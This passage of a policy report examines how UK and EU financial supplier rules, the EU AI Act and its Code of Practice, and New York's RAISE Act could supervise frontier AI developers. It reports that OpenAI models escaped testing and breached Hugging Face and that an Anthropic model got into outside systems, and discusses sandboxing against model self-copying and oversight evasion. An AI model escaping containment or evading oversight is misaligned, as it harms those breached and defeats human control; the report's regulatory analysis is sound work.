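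A bank that kept using a banned service would still risk a fine under the regulators' ordinary powers over banks, because anyone who breaches a disciplinary notice counts as having breached the Act itself. The supplier would risk a fine only if it was also an authorised financial firm.

The regulators would find the ban hard to use because they must first be satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates a supplier because losing its services could threaten either, so barring a major cloud company overnight would almost certainly fail the test. The regulators could more plausibly restrict new contracts, impose conditions or phase out one service slowly. For most purposes, their leverage comes from their power to give the supplier directions and the supplier's wish to avoid public criticism.

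A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) questioned whether direct regulation of suppliers adds a redundant layer, since financial firms must still investigate their suppliers and plan for failures. There will be some duplication, but a bank can examine only its own contract and cannot tell how many of its competitors the same failure would disrupt. A small bank also has little chance of getting Amazon to change how it runs a data centre.

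### The nine British designations

The Treasury announced the first designations on 10 July 2026, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and they took effect three days later. They covered four companies that sell cloud computing: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Treasury's finding that over 65% of UK organisations depend on the four for computing infrastructure. Under the rules, the companies' interim self-assessments were due by 13 October.

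Five more firms followed on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock is best known as an investment manager, but it also sells Aladdin, a system that other institutions use to manage their investments. Bloomberg supplies market data, Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology, and Broadridge processes trades and shareholder communications.

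A critical supplier does not have to be large. Form3, in the November group, is small compared with Microsoft. The Treasury is also willing to designate American companies directly. The November group includes BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., whereas in July the Treasury had named European subsidiaries. Direct designation would be useful for supervising an AI developer that makes its important decisions in San Francisco.

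In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the regulators said their role is limited to the resilience of the systemic services that each company provides to finance. Designation does not license or endorse a company. The law sets no maximum number of critical suppliers, but the government expects the total to stay small.

### Designation under the EU's DORA

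*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (EUR-Lex, 2022), the official text of DORA, makes three agencies responsible for overseeing suppliers: the European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). These agencies decide which suppliers to designate, without needing a finance minister's agreement.

The agencies apply four criteria. The first is how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it. The second is the importance of those firms, especially the banks and insurers that supervisors already class as systemically important. The third is how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, and the fourth is how hard the supplier would be to replace. Reliance can be indirect, so a bank that reaches a model through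 another software company still counts as relying on the model's developer.

The agencies began the designation process by collecting the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires every financial firm to keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, a supplier then has six weeks to object before the agencies make a final decision. The law exempts some companies, including those that serve only their own corporate group. A supplier that the agencies have not chosen may ask to be designated.

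On 18 November 2025 the agencies published their first list, which named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as a mixture of large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and financial technology specialists. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names, among others, the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The agencies update the list every year.

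### The lead overseer and its powers

Each designated supplier has one of the three agencies as its lead overseer, depending on who the supplier's customers are. If banks hold more of those customers' total assets than insurers or investment firms do, the European Banking Authority is the lead overseer. The supplier pays fees to cover the cost of oversight.

The lead overseer assesses whether the supplier properly manages the technology risk it may pose to financial firms. It can request information, investigate and inspect the supplier, with help from examiners from national authorities. It can then issue recommendations, for example on how quickly the supplier installs patches, how it encrypts data or whether it should use a particular subcontractor. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it doesn't respond or gives a poor explanation, the lead overseer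 makes that public.

Unlike the British regulators, the lead overseer can impose financial penalties on a supplier, but only for withholding information, resisting an investigation or inspection, or failing to report what it has done about the overseer's recommendations. A supplier that cooperates fully can reject a recommendation without incurring a financial penalty. The penalty accrues daily until the supplier complies, because it is meant to compel cooperation.

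Springlex (2022) reproduces the formula. For each day of non-compliance the lead overseer may charge up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year, for no more than six months:

maximum penalty = 1% × (annual turnover ÷ 365) × days of non-compliance

Under DORA, a supplier that refuses to cooperate can owe up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The total can reach about 0.5% of its annual turnover, whatever the supplier's size. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion last year, for example, could owe up to €1 million a day, or roughly €182 million in all. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. A large company determined to keep inspectors away from something could afford the DORA penalty, though the publicity might hurt it more.

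A supplier that ignores a recommendation can still lose business, because supervisors can act on its customers. The national authority that supervises a bank, or the ECB for the largest ones, can warn the bank about the risk the lead overseer found. As a last resort, it can require the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the supplier has dealt with the problem, or to end the contract if necessary. Like the British ban, suspending a service that many banks need could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

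The lead overseer's powers are also limited outside the EU, where it may inspect premises only if the supplier consents, the visit relates directly to services for EU financial firms, and the local authorities have been notified and do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the agencies would have over American cloud providers, even with some of the providers' EU subsidiaries on the list. The same doubts would apply to an AI developer that trains and tests its models in the United States.

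### Cooperation between London and the EU

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg have companies on both lists, so British and EU officials may ask the same engineers about the same outage. In January 2026 the three EU agencies signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. The British regulators say it supports coordination and information sharing about critical suppliers.

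Such an agreement can spare a supplier from running two nearly identical tests and alert one side to a weakness the other has found. It gives neither side new powers, so the Treasury would still have to decide for itself whether to designate an AI developer that the EU had designated. Suppliers have an interest in how well the arrangement works. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said of his company's designation that "a coherent global approach will be key."

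### Whether Anthropic or OpenAI could be designated

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the agencies' joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reported only that the law could eventually apply to AI developers.

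Developers might volunteer for oversight because it could make selling to banks easier. A developer that wants to sell to hundreds of banks has to answer security questions from each of them, and a recognised overseer might shorten those conversations. Cloud companies also politely welcomed the British regime. A developer might also prefer a regime that concentrates on keeping services running to one that could delay a release.

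In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee has pressed for the same step. Its early 2026 report on AI in financial services urged the government to use the regime for AI and cloud providers, according to *Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News, 2026), which covered the first four designations. The Treasury has so far acted on this recommendation for cloud providers but not for AI providers.

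The best evidence of dependence on outside AI suppliers comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Wraight (2026) described in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Financial firms listed their AI systems and rated how much each one mattered. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems in the highest category, up from 35% in 2024. Across all systems, their share was 39%, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022.

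The 53% covers AI from any outside supplier, including small companies that sell a single fraud-detection tool, so it doesn't measure dependence on Anthropic or OpenAI. Firms put only about 7% of their AI systems in the highest category, so systems that are both highly important and externally supplied make up less than 4% of the total. Ten of these firms account for 43% of all the systems reported.

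Still, the trend strengthens the case for designation. The number of highly important systems has grown since 2024, even though their share of the total has fallen. Dependence on critical suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents now, and they expect that share to reach 63% within one to three years. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If banks can't inspect these systems, there is a case for having an official who can inspect them.

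Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports a similar warning from the ECB that AI is concentrating the activities of banks and funds among a few American suppliers, so that one breakdown could spread. The ECB recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange alternatives.

Whether a developer counts as critical may depend on how easily banks can replace its model. A bank that uses a model to draft emails could switch to a competitor's within days. Replacing a model at the centre of its fraud checks would take much longer, because the bank would have to test the new one on the same cases and check that its errors were tolerable. As long as most uses are as easy to switch as drafting emails, a developer could supply every large bank and still not be critical. That probably explains some of the officials' caution about timing.

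Some oversight of AI models may come through the companies already on the lists. Google's designated cloud business sells its own Gemini models, and Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their clouds. British rules require a critical supplier to take reasonable steps to ensure that any subcontractor essential to a systemic service cooperates with the regulators and gives them relevant information. If a model became essential to such a service, its developer would have some obligation to cooperate even without being designated. That obligation would come through the cloud company, however, and the regulators could not give the developer a direction.

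### Supplier failure and misuse of a model

Suppose the Treasury designated a frontier developer, and an outage at the developer left twenty banks without the system that screens their payments. The regime would then work as Parliament intended. The developer would have to report the outage promptly, follow a plan it had rehearsed with its customers and explain the cause afterwards. It would also have to report any theft of the banks' data from the developer.

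If a criminal used the same developer's model to break into a bank that had never bought anything from the company, the developer would have no incident to report under the British definition. Its service would have run normally, none of its financial customers would have lost access, and it would never have held the victim's data. The developer would probably have nothing to report even if the bank were a customer, because the attack would not have come through the service the bank had bought.

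The escape in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face would probably also have gone unreported, unless it had disrupted a service to finance or exposed financial customers' data. A developer that discovered during testing that its next model could take over a well-secured network would not yet have an incident to report.

Both laws designate companies according to how much finance depends on their services, rather than how much their products could help attackers. They could therefore cover a developer whose mediocre model ran in every bank's back office, but not one that had the world's most capable hacking model and no financial customers. Neither law covers a model that attackers have downloaded and run on their own machines if its developer has no services to interrupt.

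DORA's wording is slightly broader. The lead overseer considers the technology risk that a supplier "may pose to financial entities", which arguably includes the risk from a model capable of attacking banks. But the law directs the assessment mainly at services that support financial firms' important functions, and lists matters such as availability, security and continuity. An overseer would have to stretch a text written for cloud computing to judge a model's hacking ability.

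The sanctions are even less suited to misuse, because they protect banks from relying on an unsound supplier but not from attacks by the supplier's other customers. If regulators found a developer's safeguards against misuse by hackers too weak and barred it from serving banks, criminals would keep their access, while the banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software. An EU order to suspend the service would have the same effect.

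Supporters of designation can answer that the access would still be worth having. To judge whether a developer can keep its service running, officials would have to examine how it secures its systems, who can reach its models and how it isolates its tests, because an intruder or an escaped model could bring the service down. They would also see how the developer prepares a new version before giving it to banks. The British regulators could require documents from the parent company as well as from the subsidiary that signs the contracts. They would also develop staff who understand these companies and know whom to call, which no financial authority can do quickly in a crisis.

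This argument is good but limited. In Wills's terms, designation would provide much of the first element of supervision, access to non-public information, but much less of the second, discretion to act on it. The British regulators can also demand only the information they reasonably need to oversee services to finance. They might be able to demand test results on a model's hacking ability if the developer sold that model to banks, but the demand would be harder to justify for a model still in development. An official who found something alarming would need a lawful way to pass it to another body, and that body would need its own powers to act.

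The British power of direction might offer a way round this. The Act lets each regulator direct a critical supplier to do, or not do, anything it considers "necessary or expedient" for its objectives, and one of the Bank of England's objectives is to protect financial stability. Unlike the power to make rules, the power of direction is not expressly confined to services for financial firms. Read literally, it could allow the Bank to tell a designated developer to delay a model that threatened the banking system. But the regulators have said publicly that their oversight is limited to the resilience of services to finance, and a developer would surely challenge such an order at the tribunal. If the developer disobeyed, the Bank itself could again only censure it and restrict its business with finance. The Bank would have a much stronger legal basis for stopping a dangerous release if Parliament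 had explicitly given it that job.

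## How the EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models

The EU already has a supervisor for AI models themselves, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. DORA, by contrast, covers a developer only if the financial system depends on it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

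### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act puts fairly light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Commission describes these as very advanced models that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, or society as a whole (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*).

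The main test for the stricter category is how much computation went into training. The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. The EU did not change the threshold when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

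A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore find out about a model during training. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Computation is easy to measure in advance but is only a rough guide to hacking ability. By training a smaller model on specialised data, a developer could produce one that is good at hacking but stays under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. The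 Commission designates a model for what it can do or how widely it is used, whereas the British Treasury designates a company because banks rely on its services.

### Developers' duties under the Act

Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and explain it to those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

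Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The developer must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
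- It must keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

These duties are broad. The Act does not state how good a model must be at hacking before its developer must act, or how many days "undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and is the most detailed standard now in use for monitoring frontier developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that model testing generally has little basis in regulation, and treats the EU's duties and the Code as the main exception.

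### What the Code requires before release

A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five working days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. During development, the developer runs lighter tests at points it set in advance, such as whenever training reaches a certain amount of computation. It runs full tests before release.

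Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; harmful manipulation of people; and "cyber offence". The Code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model may do this by making such attacks much easier for people with little skill, or much more damaging. The Code's examples include automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, both abilities that AISI tests.

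Each developer defines its own tiers of hacking risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, because the Code sets no common threshold. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, since a weaker effort could make a dangerous model look safe. The developer then considers its safeguards, leaves a margin for error and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must not release the model.

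Developers can revise their tiers as models improve, which is quicker than amending a law. But each developer decides how much hacking risk is too much, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to set a high limit. The AI Office can challenge that limit, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to look for evaluators.

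Finally, the developer writes a Model Report describing its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. It must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The AI Office may therefore first see the full results on release day. The Act doesn't require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval.

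### Monitoring after release

Developers must keep monitoring how people use a model once it is on the market. To support this monitoring, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to its chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can test what an attacker could do after bypassing the others. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow reasonable rules. Without this protection, evaluators who feared losing access or being sued would be unlikely to publish embarrassing results.

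A developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. A material change calls for an earlier update. These updates partly address the problem that a new version can make test results out of date, as happened with Mythos Preview. Six months is still a long time at the current pace of development. OpenAI took less than that to go from a model that failed Zero Energy to two that beat it.

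The Code also requires developers to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside thieves and their own staff. They must take precautions, such as running the model in a sandbox, in case it tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage its surroundings. Roughly this kind of protection failed in the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach.

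### Incident deadlines

The Code sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay", which depend on the harm. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including cyberattacks and theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
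| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. Its reports cover what happened, who suffered harm, what caused the incident and how the developer is responding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's law also varies its deadlines by severity, while New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline.

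Developers have twice as long to report a death as a security breach. One reason may be that a breach can spread while officials wait for a report, whereas a developer may need time to establish whether its model contributed to a death.

These rules cover more than the ones for critical suppliers. A developer whose model helped a criminal break into a bank would probably have to report a serious breach, even if the bank was not its customer. But the developer would first have to learn that its model was involved, and a bank that has just been attacked rarely knows which model the attacker used. Signatories are expected to look for signs of incidents, for example in media reports and research papers, but the reporting period may still start late or never.

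### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The first list of signatories, which it published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

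Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other developers must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate method, which probably means more questions and less certainty about whether their answers will be accepted. Signing does not give a developer immunity or a legal presumption that it complies; only a formal standard can give it that presumption. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code.

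### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission holds the legal powers to supervise developers of general-purpose models and exercises them through the AI Office. The office prefers to start with informal discussions, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", about how a developer tests its models and reduces risk. If these are not enough, it can escalate.

The AI Office can request documents and information from developers. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

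If the documents are not enough to resolve the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it can demand access through the interface that software developers use, or deeper technical access, including to source code.

The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, it can also require measures to reduce the risk. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, these might include stronger filters or limiting some functions to vetted users. The Commission may discuss the problem with the developer first, and can make the developer's commitments binding.

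The most severe measures are to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could comply quickly. Recall is much less useful for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can collect the copies that people have already downloaded.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure, if it did so intentionally or negligently. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the ceiling:

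maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to about €1.1 billion, roughly six times the most it could owe under DORA for refusing to cooperate. Unlike DORA's fines, the AI Act's also cover failures to manage the risk itself.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office more to supervise. The office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer or a company in the same group also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that national authorities still supervise some of these systems. The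 change is useful for cyber security because many safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for suspicious use, are part of the product rather than the model. The Omnibus also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, noted that the delay did not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

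### How the AI Office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The office also asked these developers how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

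The tone had changed since the spring and early summer. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler recalls a very cooperative approach before August, based on his experience representing several developers. By 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

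He was answering a question about the incidents with OpenAI's models. An Anthropic model had also got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing that summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

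On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules. The AI Office has shown that it can get answers, though it sent its formal questions about the Hugging Face breach about three months after the breach was disclosed. It is still unclear whether the Office can make a developer change its practices.

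### Whether the Act reaches testing and internal use

The Act may not cover the two cases, because it does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption covers both escapes because they happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over the kind of failure that has alarmed people most so far.

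There are decent arguments that the Act still applies. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover later tests of a model that is already on sale. Nor does it cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is a stretch to call an accidental escape from a sandbox real-world testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc. The Commission's case looks strongest for a model that was already available in the EU, or soon would be. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which suggests that the company did not want to rely on the exemption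 alone.

A model that its developer never intends to sell is harder to cover. Mehta observes that tools built purely for a developer's own use remain largely outside any formal regime, even though developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A developer could also sell a model everywhere except the EU, and somebody could still use it to attack a European bank. The Commission could not order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, because the model was never sold there.

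Developers want European customers, so their best public models usually come under the Act, and the duty to notify the AI Office during training gives it some warning. That helps less with a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* notes that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, access. Virkkunen said that from August such access would be mandatory where necessary, but this applies only to models the Act covers.

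### Staffing and developers' own tests

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. They cover every developer of models with systemic risk, and they handle risks from weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

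The office has so few staff that it depends heavily on what developers tell it. Pour Demain, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders this autumn. In Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check them, for example on how much computation a developer used and how its evaluations turned out.

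However, the AI Office can draw on others for help. The Scientific Panel includes specialists in cyber offence and model evaluation, and held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents. The office can also hire outside experts, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. According to Mätzler, it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Insiders may be the best check on a developer that leaves a bad result out of its report. Bank supervisors also rely on banks' own figures and verify a selection of them.

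Bank supervisors have had decades to learn how to spot false figures, and they have many more people to do it than the AI Office has. Checking a claim about a model's hacking ability can also be slow, as AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy showed. Unless the AI Office has comparable tests ready before a model is released, its power to evaluate the model will be of limited use in the first weeks, when a dangerous mistake would matter most. Borrowing AISI's tests or staff would be quicker than rebuilding everything at the AI Office.

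### Whether the rules delay new models

Developers and some policy researchers worry that strict rules will make companies release their models late in Europe, or not at all. This would hurt cybersecurity, since European defenders would have to wait for tools that attackers elsewhere could already use.

The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They looked at 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared when each became available in the EU and the UK with its release in the United States. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

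Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The dataset has 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model as soon as Americans could. Delays have become less common, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

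Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of delays, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight-year study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study therefore provides good evidence about the effects of privacy law but very little about what the AI Office's new powers will do.

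The method has weaknesses too. Companies don't always explain a delay, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulators publicly. Counting releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design and apply rules.

Some delays would be a sign that supervision was working. Virkkunen has urged developers to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). If a developer held a model back in Europe for three weeks to fix a safeguard that evaluators had broken, GovAI's dataset would record a delay caused by regulation. The dataset would not record a delay if the developer held the model back everywhere, as it probably should.

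## New York's choice of its financial regulator to oversee AI developers

New York has chosen the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers, to oversee frontier developers. From 1 January 2027, a new office inside the department will administer the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Unlike the British and EU regimes for critical suppliers, the Act applies to a developer whether or not any bank depends on it.

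### How DFS got the job

The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 relied on the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a billion dollars in damage. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

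Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Technology companies had also pressed for changes, and Hochul wanted a common standard with California, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the legislature finished passing the agreed amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

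The amendment replaced the entire text. Legislators dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, cut the maximum fines by 90% and created the office in DFS. DFS will monitor developers, but the Attorney General can still sue them and will seek most of the penalties.

### Which developers the Act covers

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model.

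A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties and all the fines apply only to large developers. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a Californian company with customers there has to comply. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

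The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up might raise billions from investors and train a model that is very good at hacking before selling anything. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model on release, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

### What developers must publish and report

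A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

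The Act requires detail on each subject but sets no minimum standard of safety. Each developer sets its own thresholds for danger, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, which makes the promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise little.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, stating such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact information to protect, for example, trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

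Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer also sends the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer never sells, so the office could learn of some risks that EU regulators would miss. But it would receive only summaries, and New York's law gives it no express right to see the underlying tests.

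All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Including reasonable belief makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

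### Which cyberattacks developers would have to report

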